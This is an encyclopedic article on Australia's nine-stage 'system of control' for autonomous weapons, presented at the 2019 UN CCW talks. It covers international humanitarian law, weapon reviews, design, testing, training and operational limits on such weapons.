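# Australia's system of control for autonomous weapons

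## Autonomous weapons, the law of attack and the 2019 talks

Australia's "system of control" is the Australian government's name for nine stages at which, it says, humans control a weapon and how a military uses it. The stages run from a government's first decisions about what its military should acquire to the evaluation of an operation after it has ended. Australia presented the idea in March 2019 at the United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets by themselves. States at those talks disagree about what part people must play when such a weapon attacks. Australia argued that people can exercise control at many points in a weapon's life, and that the moment of attack need not always be one of them. Some critics hold that a person has to judge each attack close to when it happens. Others accept Australia's structure but complain that nobody has yet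 written down how good the control at each stage must be.

### Activation and engagement

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages (applies force to) particular targets without further human intervention. A soldier with a rifle picks the target before pulling the trigger. An autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it, so the operator may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

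Some armoured vehicles carry a simple weapon of this kind, an active protection system, which can detect and intercept incoming munitions autonomously. The Australian Parliament's *Legal issues*, a chapter of a 2015 Senate committee report, includes it among its examples. Suppose the crew activates the system as the vehicle enters a dangerous stretch of road. Twenty minutes later somebody fires a rocket at the vehicle, and the system engages the rocket, detecting and destroying it before anyone inside could have reacted. No human made a decision about that particular rocket. The crew had made a more general decision that, along that stretch of road, the system should shoot down whatever its sensors classed as an incoming munition.

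This is an easy case, because the target is a rocket and the weapon guards only the space around one vehicle. A loitering munition (an expendable armed drone that searches an area and dives on a target) can put far more time and distance between the two events, and its target may have people in it. It is hard to tell from a weapon's appearance whether it is autonomous. Many armed drones are not, because a remote operator picks every target, and some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence. Other weapons have autonomous modes that a human supervises, such as the Aegis air defence system that the Senate committee expected on Australia's new destroyers.

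### The law of attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how armed forces fight. Three of its duties apply to every attack. Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States restated them for autonomous weapons in *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), a joint proposal to the Geneva talks. Distinction means that a force may direct its attacks only against military objectives, never against civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality means that the expected harm to civilians from an attack on a lawful target must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. Precautions are the steps people must take, when planning and conducting an attack, to spare civilians as far as is practicable in the circumstances at the time.

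Proportionality is the hardest of the three to hand to a machine. Sanders (2024), a legal practitioner and former Australian Army legal officer, points out in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* that the comparison is not mathematical, and that the military value of a strike changes with the surrounding situation, the time and the place. A sensor that recognises only launchers cannot distinguish a rocket launcher in an empty field from the same launcher beside a full bus. The main legal question in the dispute over Australia's approach is whether a commander can make the comparison before activating the weapon, for targets it has yet to find.

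All these duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals. The six states wrote that IHL places no obligations on machines, as the Geneva group had agreed in 2019. So if a weapon strikes a market, the legal inquiry concerns the people who designed, approved and activated it.

A further duty applies long before any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Australia ratified in 1991, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether the weapon inherently causes unnecessary suffering or is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a force could use it lawfully at all. They also check it against any treaty on that type of weapon. Each state chooses its own method, and few have described theirs in public. Article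 36 (2016), a British organisation that shares its name with the provision, counted six states that had outlined their procedures, even briefly, in the talks on autonomous weapons. A review covers a weapon and its planned uses, so it cannot establish that a particular attack some years later will be proportionate.

### From defining machines to describing people

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover specific weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 states parties, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and they decide by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol.

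The parties began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, informally at first. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the work. Any state party may join it, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups attend. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that states deliberately gave the group a broad mandate. After three years of informal meetings, they were still far apart on what the problem was and what to do about it.

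By 2019 the group had still not settled which weapons the talks covered. India proposed the capacity to learn by itself, or to redefine a mission, as a key characteristic. Costa Rica and Peru found that too narrow. Russia wanted to discuss future weapons with advanced artificial intelligence and to leave out existing systems. The difficulty was partly technical. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) records delegations' observations that autonomy is a spectrum, that understandings of it shift as technology advances, and that one weapon can have different degrees of it in different functions. But a definition also determines whose weapons any new rule covers. A narrow definition would limit the rules to weapons that nobody yet has, while a wide one would include weapons already in existing arsenals. The law professor Noam Lubell later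 told a UK parliamentary committee that it is very hard to write a definition that excludes systems in use for decades, such as certain radar-homing missiles.

Many delegations therefore preferred to talk about the human role, which they could do without first agreeing on the machine. There was a reason of substance too, since questions of accountability are questions about people. In 2018 the group's chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, drew up a list of "touch points" between humans and machines, which he numbered from zero:

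- 0: the political decisions that come before any development
- 1: the research, and the building of the weapon
- 2: the tests that it must pass before anyone certifies it
- 3: its deployment, with the training of its users and the chain of command above them
- 4: its use, including any decision to call an attack off
- 5: a review of the results afterwards

Australia's nine stages follow much the same order, from political direction to evaluation. Gill's list identifies the points where people can act on a weapon or its use, but does not specify how much they must do at each. The group recommended further discussion of the "extent and quality" of human involvement in each phase. It said only that human responsibility "could extend" to intervention after activation, where possible or feasible, if compliance with IHL made it necessary.

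### How Australia came to submit its paper

Australia's early contributions were tentative. At the first informal meeting in 2014 its representative, Peter Woolcott, said the topic had raised more questions than answers, and Australia made no statement at the April 2015 meeting. In October 2014 the Australian Senate asked one of its committees to study the use of unmanned vehicles by the Australian Defence Force (ADF). Autonomous weapons came up in the inquiry, and the committee took a firmer position on them than the government later did.

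In its June 2015 report to the Australian Parliament, the committee was "not convinced" that IHL and existing arms control agreements should be the only rules for autonomous weapons. It thought a separate regime might become necessary, probably as a new protocol to the CCW, and recommended that Australia support international efforts to establish one. It also recommended that the ADF review its own policies. The committee did not regard the weapons as plainly unlawful and accepted that a sufficiently advanced system might one day comply with IHL better than a stressed pilot, but it wanted regulation until there was enough evidence that such systems could follow the law.

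The Department of Defence told the same inquiry that a trained operator would remain responsible for applying any lethal force. Rear Admiral Peter Quinn added that Australia's unmanned systems kept "a human in the loop", with an operator in ultimate control, and that this would remain so if the ADF ever sought to arm them. Sanders reads the 2019 system of control as allowing a fully autonomous weapon to make lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it, provided that design choices and limits on deployment kept it within the law. That is compatible with Defence's first statement, because an operator can be responsible for force without choosing each target, but it is harder to reconcile with Quinn's.

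By 2018 the government opposed a ban for the time being and wanted the Geneva talks to look at what armed forces already do. Its paper for the GGE, *The Australian Article 36 Review Process*, covered its legal review of new weapons. Then, that November, its *Australian Statement* (2018) called a ban "premature", arguing that states had no agreed definition, that few people yet understood the technology or how militaries might use it, and that delegations even disagreed about whether such weapons existed. The statement asked for more discussion of how modern militaries exercise human control, and added that uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility.

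*Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (March 2019) gave the account the government had asked for. Australia's delegation presented it on the first morning of the session, when the chair had asked states how humans control existing weapons with autonomous functions, such as air defences, mines and loitering weapons. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), a report of that meeting, Australia described a system that "incrementally builds upon itself" by embedding controls in design, development, training and use. Sanders uses a soldier's rifle to illustrate how the decision to fire is the last of many human decisions. Before the soldier fires, a government has decided to buy the rifle, testers have checked that it works as expected, lawyers have confirmed that its performance is lawful, instructors have taught the soldier its limits, and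 commanders have set the conditions for firing it.

Most states spoke of "human control". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that Australia and the United States objected to the phrase because people could interpret "control" in different and even contradictory ways. The United States preferred "human judgment". In the paper, Australia kept the word "control" but applied it to a whole system of military processes, so it could say that humans control a weapon without saying that somebody controls each engagement.

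### What states agreed and where they divided

The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) lists the points that still lacked consensus. The chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, wrote it from his own point of view and named no countries, so it is better evidence of which positions states took than of how many held each one. He reported that all delegations believed humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of force and can exercise it at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. "A few" described national procedures for controlling weapons and the use of force across those stages, which was Australia's position. He also recorded the view that human judgment must be reasonably close in time to an attack to remain valid.

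Delegations also disagreed about supervision. Several thought that human control depended on being able to intervene after activation. Others answered that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene, and that many weapons already in service cannot be supervised in real time. This is a good objection to requiring constant supervision, but it does not address the argument about timing. A soldier who fires a bullet cannot call it back but judged the target a second earlier, whereas a munition that searches for six hours may strike something no person has ever considered, even if it has a working abort button.

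The group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the states parties adopted in November 2019. Ten came from the 2018 session, where they were labelled "possible". The first is that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons. Others call for accountability through a responsible chain of human command, a legal determination on each new weapon, risk assessment during design and testing, and safeguards against hacking and theft. Two bear directly on Australia's approach. Principle (b) reads: "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". This is because accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and states should consider this responsibility across the weapon's entire life cycle. Principle (c), added in 2019, concerns interaction between humans and machines, which "may take various forms and be implemented at various stages of the life cycle" and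 should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. The amount of interaction needed depends on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities.

Principle (c) is close to Australia's position, and Australia's supporters can fairly cite it, but it does not settle the dispute in their favour. A state that insists on judgment near the attack can accept the whole principle and still argue that, for some weapons, only such judgment will ensure compliance. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin note that states could not agree on the type or degree of control for the different stages, and that the group's final report dropped "human control" as a stand-alone term because the United States insisted. Moyes (2019), in a commentary on the principles for the organisation Article 36, was scathing about the first one, arguing that it added nothing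 because everyone already took it for granted that IHL applies to weapons in armed conflict.

Seven years later, the legal form of any new rules is still undecided. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should bind the states that join it.

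## Controls before a weapon enters service: law, design, testing and training

*Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Vine, 2020), an ADF planning document, describes Australia's 2019 paper and its 2018 paper on legal review as an attempt to show that existing IHL is sufficient to regulate current and envisaged weapons. According to Digital Watch, Australia submitted the 2019 paper alongside the earlier one. The 2018 paper explained a single check on a new weapon, and the 2019 paper placed that check in a much longer sequence. If people already control weapons throughout that sequence, the case for a new treaty is weaker. Australia drew that conclusion openly in 2019, saying there was no need for a specific ban "at this time" if states uphold their existing obligations.

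### The nine stages

Kate Devitt and Damian Copeland, researchers at the University of Queensland, list the stages under the headings of the 2019 paper. They describe the controls as legal, policy, technical and professional. The headings, as Devitt and Copeland (2022), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, give them, are:

1. Legal and Policy Framework
2. Design and Development
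3. Testing, Evaluation and Review
4. Acceptance, Training and Certification
5. Pre-deployment Selection
6. Weapon Use Parameters
7. Pre-deployment Certification and Training
8. Strategic and Military Controls for the Use of Force
9. After-Action Evaluation

The first four cover the period from the earliest policy decisions until the weapon is in service with trained operators. The other five cover its use on an operation.

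Sanders instead starts the system with the government's strategic priorities and does not mention a legal and policy framework as a stage. Devitt and Copeland are the better guide to the order, because they list the stages one by one while Sanders summarises the system in her own words. The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, since a government's strategic priorities are a form of policy and so fit under the first heading. This is an inference from the heading, though, and Australia may have meant something narrower. Sanders also treats testing and legal review as separate stages. Devitt and Copeland's list has no stage called "legal review", and the obvious place for it is under Testing, Evaluation and Review.

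The headings give little information about who does what. Sanders supplies some of the missing detail, and two Defence publications from 2020 supply more, but both publications came after the Geneva paper and neither is doctrine (the ADF's authoritative guidance on how it operates). One of them, Vine's document, is a "joint concept", which the ADF uses to propose ideas about a future force and then test them. The other is a report on a workshop about ethical artificial intelligence, and its cover states that it does not represent an official position of Defence.

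### Legal and policy framework

Some of this framework is law that Australia has already accepted, including the rules on attack and the duty to review new weapons. The rest is policy. Sanders points to white papers, strategic reviews and artificial intelligence strategies, in which the government tells the military what to acquire and in what broad settings to consider using it. Ministers base these decisions on what they think Australia may have to fight, and usually make them long before anyone has designed a particular weapon. Sanders notes that decades may pass between a weapon's conception and its deployment.

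Vine's concept illustrates how such guidance turns into a demand for weapons. The government's 2020 Defence Strategic Update warned that new weapons in the region were challenging Australia's military edge, and it told Defence to become more self-reliant and make the ADF more lethal in high-intensity operations. Vine takes up both tasks. He argues that adversaries will fight at machine speed, and that it is "not a matter of if, but when" Defence will have to adopt robotic and autonomous systems, including some that apply lethal force. He suggests that the ADF could move from a few large, expensive platforms to many small, cheap ones, each able to do a single job.

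Vine expects the ADF to move from one operator controlling one machine to one operator controlling a swarm, and eventually to one operator guiding a swarm that controls its own actions. That last operator could hardly approve every target. A government that pays for such a force therefore partly decides how much human judgment will be possible in an attack, even if no minister considers the question in those terms.

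Defence doctrine adds general duties of command. Devitt and Copeland quote its definition of command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment, which includes responsibility for using available resources effectively. The ADF's leadership doctrine makes leaders responsible for pursuing their goals lawfully and ethically, and it allows no exceptions. These duties apply equally to a commander with an autonomous weapon and to one with a rifle company, but they are little help in deciding what to leave to the weapon. Vine wrote that doctrine in 2020 did not adequately consider the command and control of robotic and autonomous systems.

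For an autonomous weapon, somebody has to make that decision as a matter of policy. Sanders argues that Australia must work out which rules of IHL depend too heavily on context for software to account for them, and which judgments must be made in real time. The Royal Australian Air Force said in 2019 that it would continuously evaluate which decisions machines can make and which humans must make, but this commitment doesn't tell designers which decisions belong in each group. When Sanders wrote in 2024, Australia had not yet published its principles for responsible military artificial intelligence. The legal part of the framework binds every later stage, but the policy part gives engineers and reviewers much less to apply.

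### Design and development

The engineers of an autonomous weapon do part of the target selection in advance, because they write the criteria it uses to recognise something it may strike, whereas a rifle's designer affects only its range and accuracy.

If Defence wants a loitering munition that can destroy mobile rocket launchers, engineers have to decide which sensor readings count as a launcher, how close the match must be, and what should make the munition break off its dive. Sanders says a reviewer would have to assess, for example, whether the weapon can abort a strike when other objects appear within the radius in which its warhead would cause collateral harm. An operator can later choose where and when to launch the munition, but cannot at that point give it the ability to detect a bus if the engineers did not.

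Designers can also write restrictions into the software. Sanders suggests a control, set during programming or deployment, that stops a weapon from carrying out a strike when it has no means of assessing whether the strike would be proportionate. Such a limit is stronger than an instruction because it still works when an operator is tired or has misread the orders. However, it depends on the designer foreseeing which situations the weapon would be unable to assess.

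Vine describes an imaginary aircraft that shows how such choices fit together. Its sensors compare what they detect with an intelligence database and sort possible targets into categories. An operator can correct the result, and the system learns from new entries. The aircraft can prepare its weapons for an attack, but a human must confirm the attack once the rules of engagement have been met. If the aircraft loses its communications link, it does not attack, and it restricts its own learning because no operator can check the new data and a run of wrong labels might bias the system. Both responses are design choices. Another designer could have let the aircraft carry on attacking without the link, and the two aircraft might look identical from the outside.

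The design also limits what a commander can choose later. Vine sets out four levels of human control:

- **Full human control:** a person controls every function, directly or remotely.
- **Human in the loop:** the system does some of the work, but a person has to complete the task.
- **Human on the loop:** the system does all the work, and a person can stop or change it before the end.
- **Human starts the loop:** a person sets the parameters and starts the system, which then needs no further human action.

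Under his concept, commanders choose a level to suit the mission and the risk, but only from the levels that designers have built in. If a munition has no data link, for example, the commander cannot stop it after launch.

Defence also has to settle its data needs early. Vine says a system needs data in a usable format that represents the environment in which it will operate. He cites a civilian system for sentencing offenders, which produced biased results because past courts had given members of certain ethnic groups harsher sentences. A military target recogniser might have a similar problem if it were trained on pictures of vehicles in a desert and then used in a wet, crowded port. Vine wants Defence to plan its data collection early in acquisition, because a project that buys the system first will lack the datasets needed to make it operational. He also wants the data and algorithms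 kept secure, since an adversary who captured a machine could study both for weaknesses.

The workshop report contains the most practical proposals for this stage. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, drew on a meeting in Canberra in mid-2019 that brought together 104 people from 45 organisations. The organisers developed three tools:

- **A checklist.** The project team describes the military context, the types of decision that the system will support and how it will work with human operators. The team also covers protection against misuse, the ethical frameworks it will use, the experts it will consult and the methods by which it will verify the system.
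- **A risk matrix.** For each activity the team records the ethical issue, the risk to the project if nobody deals with it, the planned action, a timetable and the person or body responsible.
- **A Legal, Ethical and Assurance Program Plan.** The contractor writes this formal plan for larger programs whose ethical risk is above a certain threshold, and it becomes part of the project documents.

The plan is probably the most useful of the three for a system of control because it gives Defence something to check the contractor's work against. Devitt and Copeland cite an analyst, Lockman, who thought contractors would have a reason to take it seriously, since an overlooked risk could delay a project or compromise the sale. They also report that the company Athena AI had adopted the framework and that Australia was trialling it in an exercise with allies. Devitt co-wrote both publications, so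 this is not an outside assessment. A complete set of forms would also be evidence only that people had thought about the risks, not that the munition can tell a launcher from a lorry.

### Testing and evaluation

For most weapons, testers give the system a set of stimuli and check whether it responds as its designers intended. If it passes, Defence trusts it. Vine argues that this method suits what he calls automatic systems, which follow fixed rules, but not the other kinds he expects the ADF to buy.

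Vine uses "autonomous" more narrowly than most people in the Geneva debate. An air defence system that fires at anything matching preset criteria is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, but Vine calls it automatic because its rules are fixed. He calls a system "autonomic" if it works towards a task that a person has defined and responds in terms of probabilities, and "autonomous" only if it is given just a goal and works out for itself how to achieve it. In 2020 he thought that perhaps no system yet met this last definition, and suggested that the closest was AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games.

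Automatic, autonomic and autonomous systems differ in what can change after testing. An automatic system should keep giving the same response to the same stimulus. Testers can verify an autonomic system's algorithm, but its output also depends on a database, and new entries may change the result for the same picture. An autonomous system may also change its method, and people may not be able to understand the method it has chosen. Testers could confirm that it had the right goal and still not know how it would pursue that goal on a particular day.

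Vine wants Defence to stop treating trust as pass or fail. Defence would test a system in a range of scenarios to see whether it gives consistently valid results, and commanders would then decide whether they could trust it in a certain situation. They might accept a munition over open sea but refuse it near a port. Vine also wants verification before, during and after operations, because a system that learns from new data may pick up a bias it did not have when it entered service. This is sensible but asks a lot of testers, because the scenarios have to include awkward situations, and some of those will only become obvious once a war has started.

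An autonomous weapon also needs several kinds of test result. Sanders compares it with a bullet, for which testers can count how often it strikes within a certain distance of the target. An autonomous weapon has to turn sensor data into a correct identification, and it may also have to recognise when to abort. A munition might find and hit the launcher in 98 of 100 trials, but break off in only 60 of 100 when a bus drives into the danger area. A report that gave only the hit rate would make the munition look excellent and leave out the abort rate, which the lawyers would want.

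### The legal review

Defence Legal conducts the review that Article 36 requires. The reviewers decide whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". According to Vine, they also weigh the public interest, "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". The wording about humanity and public conscience comes from the Martens clause, which dates from an 1899 treaty and is meant to protect people in situations that no specific rule covers. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often appeal to the same clause, so the reviewers have to consider at least some of the concerns those campaigners raise.

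Sanders explains that legal reviewers rely on test data and information from a weapon's developers to judge whether it meets the required standard. If the testers used the wrong terrain, or the developers left out a known weakness, a lawyer may have no way of noticing. Sanders adds that even with good data, somebody has to make a policy decision about what level of performance in a particular setting amounts to legal compliance. Whether Australia has such a standard is contested.

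Devitt and Copeland say that a thorough review involves ensuring that operators understand the weapon's functions and limitations and the likely consequences of using it. They cite legal scholars who say that users must be reasonably confident about how an autonomous weapon will operate before they deploy it. On this view, reviewers should consider training as well as testing, because a weapon that is lawful when experts use it may not be lawful when used by the people it is issued to.

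The words "some or all circumstances" also allow reviewers to approve a weapon for some uses and not others. If tests showed that a munition was reliable against warships in open water but could not distinguish them from ferries in a harbour, reviewers could find it lawful at sea and unlawful in harbours. Such a condition is the review's main contribution to the rest of the system, but it has no effect unless the people who plan attacks know about it. Engineers might build it into the software, so that the munition will not search inside a harbour. Otherwise, operators must be trained to follow it, and the orders for each operation must include it. Sanders says that Australia needs to specify how later stages will enforce earlier limits on a weapon's use. She expects rules of engagement and targeting directives (orders about what a force may attack) to need more detail for these weapons than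 they do now.

Legal reviewers can achieve more if they are involved early. The duty to review a weapon already applies while a state is studying or developing it, and a lawyer who advises during design can ask for an abort function. Once the product is finished, a lawyer can still forbid or restrict it, but a redesign would be expensive and the project would have powerful supporters. Sanders likewise counts adequate legal advice during design among the real tests of Australia's approach.

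Updates are a harder problem. A rifle does not normally change after its review, but a contractor may replace an autonomous weapon's software, Defence may add new vehicles to its target database, and some systems may alter their own behaviour by learning. After any of these changes, the old test results may no longer describe the weapon that the ADF has. Article 36 covers "new" weapons but does not specify how much change makes an existing weapon new. Adding a whole class of targets would surely justify another review and correcting a spelling mistake on the operator's screen would not, but a better image recogniser is a less clear case because it might be more accurate overall and worse at recognising one kind of civilian vehicle. Vine writes that Australia's reviews are meant to ensure that both existing and new capabilities comply with the law, which suggests that legal scrutiny continues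 after a weapon enters service. Continual verification would give the lawyers evidence that something had changed, but somebody still has to decide when a change is big enough to require another review.

Governments are still exchanging views on how to carry out these reviews. Argentina submitted a questionnaire on legal review mechanisms to the March 2019 session at which Australia presented its system (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). The ADF's Directorate of Operations and International Law has since convened at least two expert meetings in Sydney on the review of autonomous weapons. The second, in April 2024, brought together government and outside experts from eight states (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2024). Although Australia has long reviewed weapons, its military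 lawyers evidently thought that reviews of autonomous ones needed further work.

### Acceptance, training and certification

Judging by its heading, this stage is where Defence both accepts the weapon into service and certifies that particular people can operate it. Both decisions depend on the test results, the legal reviewers' conditions and what trainers see when people use the weapon. Stage seven covers certification and training again, shortly before a deployment. This makes sense because an operator may have qualified two years and several software versions earlier.

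A soldier soon learns a rifle's limitations, such as its range and recoil, by firing it. An autonomous weapon's limitations may be much harder to notice. If there are no ferries at the range, an operator could run fifty successful exercises with a munition and never discover that it mistakes ferries for warships.

According to Vine, ADF personnel learn the strengths and weaknesses of their equipment mostly through practical training, exercises and operations, and develop ways of using it that avoid the weaknesses. He expects this to work less evenly with autonomous systems. Some people will not trust a system they cannot understand, so the ADF will get little benefit from buying it, while others will trust it too much because they have never seen it fail. Too much trust is the greater worry for the protection of civilians, and a course that consisted only of successful demonstrations would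 make it more common.

Vine also proposes training the machines, by exposing autonomic and autonomous systems to realistic scenarios so that they build up knowledge from the data they collect, and by holding joint exercises in which people and machines train together. When proposing this, he does not mention that a system that learns during an exercise will differ slightly afterwards from the one its operators have come to know. His call for verification throughout a system's life would help, provided that testers check the system after the exercise and somebody tells the operators what has changed. Alternatively, Defence could stop a system from learning after accepting it, and treat each later change as an update that testers, and if necessary lawyers, must approve. This would give up some of the advantage of a learning system, but Defence would know what it was deploying.

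Commanders also learn about much of the earlier work through training. Vine argues that they need enough information to decide how much human control to apply in each operating environment, and he wants Defence to give them technical advisers who can explain how a system pursues its task and what risks that creates. Commanders can plan around the harbour restriction if they know about it and the reason for it, but they might send the munition into a port if all they have is a certificate saying it passed its tests.

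## Controls on an operation: selection, limits, rules of engagement and review

After the first four stages, a weapon is lawful for certain uses and has trained operators, but nobody has yet decided to use it. Stages five to nine cover that decision and what follows. Australian officials still describe the arrangement much as they did in 2019. Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* reports Defence's evidence that a "system of controls", built from layers of governance, policies and procedures, applies to all its technologies, including autonomous weapons. Australia (2025), in a submission to the UN Secretary-General on military artificial intelligence, called the layers technical, legal and doctrinal. Both accounts list kinds of control but do not describe each stage. Much of the detail, especially for stages five to seven, has to come from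 the headings and from ordinary military practice.

According to Sanders, the 2019 paper details how the control measures and checks that apply to any military use of force could operate across an autonomous weapon's life cycle. She stresses that, as a result, people need not directly control the weapon at the moment of attack. Digital Watch adds that Australia thought controls at every stage would ensure accountability and responsibility. Neither account mentions a particular weapon that Australia took through these stages.

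### Choosing the weapon

At stage five, pre-deployment selection, planners presumably choose which of the ADF's weapons a force will take on an operation, though the heading could also cover the choice of people. Planners have to check the legal reviewers' conditions against the place where the force is going. If the reviewers approved a munition for open country and the fighting will be in a city, the planners should leave it behind or give it a narrower task. Defence told the parliamentary subcommittee that it will not deploy a weapon it cannot use in accordance with Australia's legal obligations. This commitment is a minimum, since a weapon may have some lawful use in a region and still be a bad choice for most of the work there.

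The choice of which weapons to deploy also affects which precautions the law can later require. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take feasible precautions when choosing the means and methods of an attack, to keep civilian harm low, but a commander can only choose among the weapons at hand. Suppose a force takes twenty munitions that search for targets by themselves and no drones with a live camera. If a rocket launcher turns up near a village, the commander cannot have a person view it on camera before the strike, because a planner left the camera drones in Australia two months earlier. The commander may have taken every precaution that was feasible at the time, even though the planner never had to consider the village when choosing what to send.

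### Limits on targets, area, time and number

Weapon use parameters, the sixth stage, are limits on what an autonomous weapon may do after activation. In the national replies published by the United Nations (2024), Austria lists limits on duration, geographical area, number of engagements and types of target. Austria thinks existing law is insufficient, the opposite of Australia's position in 2019, but it relies on many of the same tools. It argues that the limits a weapon needs depend on how well people understand the weapon and the context of its use, and that the operator must be able to assess the foreseeable effects of the force, both legally and morally.

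A limit on target types restricts the munition to launchers, but it works only as well as the munition can recognise them. A limit on area gives the commander a definite piece of ground to check for houses, roads and schools. Doubling the sides of a square search area from 10 to 20 kilometres increases it from 100 to 400 square kilometres, so the staff have four times as much ground to check. The time limit matters because the results of that check go out of date, since a road that is empty at five in the morning may be full of children at eight.

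A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage if the first three limits fail. A loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, so the cap is the number a commander launches. An autonomous sentry gun can fire many times, so its commander might allow it two engagements before a person has to renew permission.

Commanders can tighten one limit and relax another, for example by searching a larger area for a shorter time. They also need to know how the weapon enforces each limit. Its clock will normally keep running if an enemy jams satellite navigation, but a munition that has lost its position may not detect that it has left the search area. Its designers will have decided whether it then stops its search or continues using its estimated position. They will also have decided what it does when its time runs out, which matters because a munition that lands armed is still dangerous.

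It is slightly odd that use parameters are stage six and the strategic and military controls are stage eight, because a commander cannot sensibly draw a search area before knowing what the rules of engagement allow. Perhaps Defence sets outer limits for a weapon before any deployment, for example a maximum search of four hours, and a commander then sets tighter ones for each mission. Sanders's remark that a control may enter at programming or at deployment fits this reading, but the headings alone are not enough to confirm it.

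### Training for a particular deployment

Stages four and seven both include certification and training, but they seem to prepare people for different things. At stage four, operators learn how to launch the weapon, what its sensors can detect and which conditions the legal reviewers attached. Australia calls this "capability-specific training". At stage seven, the same people would prepare to use the weapon in a certain place, against a certain enemy and under the orders of one operation. An operator who qualified in the Australian desert might have to learn that local farmers use long trailers that look like launchers from above, that the enemy jams navigation signals along the coast, and that the latest software has changed the symbols on the screen. Certification at this stage would mean that somebody had checked the unit's readiness for the deployment.

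Sanders says one of the real tests of Australia's approach is whether operators understand a system's limitations when they use it in a novel situation. No general course can cover every such situation, so this training must largely happen at stage seven. She also told the parliamentary subcommittee that commanders and other decision-makers need training in the limitations of anything they rely on in the targeting cycle. The person who draws the search area may never have handled the munition, and the intelligence officer who reports that the farms are empty may not know how much depends on the report.

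Experience with the weapon can make the later training more necessary. RAND Australia, a research organisation, warned the subcommittee that even trained and experienced people may come to trust a mature technology over their own judgment. The Australian Human Rights Commission asked for an "informed" human who knows about this bias and actively scrutinises a system's output. Pre-deployment instructors could address the bias by simulating the planned mission and making the munition fail, so that operators practise refusing a launch as well as making one.

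### From Cabinet to activation

Stage eight covers strategic and military controls on the use of force, starting with those at the top of government. According to The Forge, Defence's website for professional military education, the constitution gives command in chief of the ADF to the Governor-General, who in practice acts on the government's advice. That advice comes from the National Security Committee of Cabinet, a group of senior ministers under the Prime Minister. The committee is the legal and ethical authority for deploying the ADF. Its members decide whether Australian forces will go to a conflict, but they would not normally expect to choose a munition's search area.

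Below the ministers, the Chief of the Defence Force commands the ADF, and the Chief of Joint Operations normally commands its operations. Orders pass down through the commanders in the field. The rules of engagement are among the most important of these orders. Devitt and Copeland write that the rules specify, among other things, the conditions a force must meet before it fires on a target. They cannot permit what IHL forbids, but they are often stricter. For example, IHL might allow an attack on a launcher at the edge of a village if the expected civilian harm was not excessive, but the rules for that operation might forbid any strike within a kilometre of a village without a general's approval.

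A soldier told to fire only at vehicles that are taking part in the fighting can look at a vehicle and decide on the spot. With an autonomous weapon, either the commander has to apply such a condition before activation, or engineers have to turn it into something the sensors can check. Devitt and Copeland caution that engineers can build legal rules into software only when the rules are clear and specific enough to encode. Many are not, and lawmakers sometimes leave them ambiguous to keep them flexible. A sensor can measure a distance of one kilometre from a village, but whether a vehicle is taking part in the fighting is much harder to measure, so a commander would have to replace that condition with a substitute, such as any launcher north of the river before dawn.

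Targeting directives narrow the permission further, for example by naming places that the force must not attack. Sanders expects both kinds of order to include extra detail, such as which uses of an autonomous weapon they authorise and which artificial intelligence tools staff may rely on in each part of the targeting process. The orders might specify, for example, who may activate a searching munition, over what ground and for how long, and who must approve a longer search.

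Finally, a commander in the field decides on a mission, and an operator enters the parameters and activates the weapon. The method from the 2019 Canberra workshop, as Devitt and Copeland summarise it, requires the commander to understand the system's behaviour and its possible consequences well enough to employ it effectively and ethically. By this point everyone in the chain has acted, but the weapon has not yet found a target. Australia's stage eight therefore relies on people being able to exercise judgment and control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. The chair of the Geneva expert group has since asked states whether people can do this in some situations, a question reproduced in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

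### Where the weapon enters the targeting process

The ADF already has a procedure for making attacks lawful, and the government has considerable confidence in it. Australia's *Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (November 2019) addressed a different subject, the use of bombs and shells in towns, and called robust targeting processes that strictly follow existing IHL the appropriate way to deal with the problem. In Geneva in March 2019, the government had likewise pointed to existing procedures when others asked for new law.

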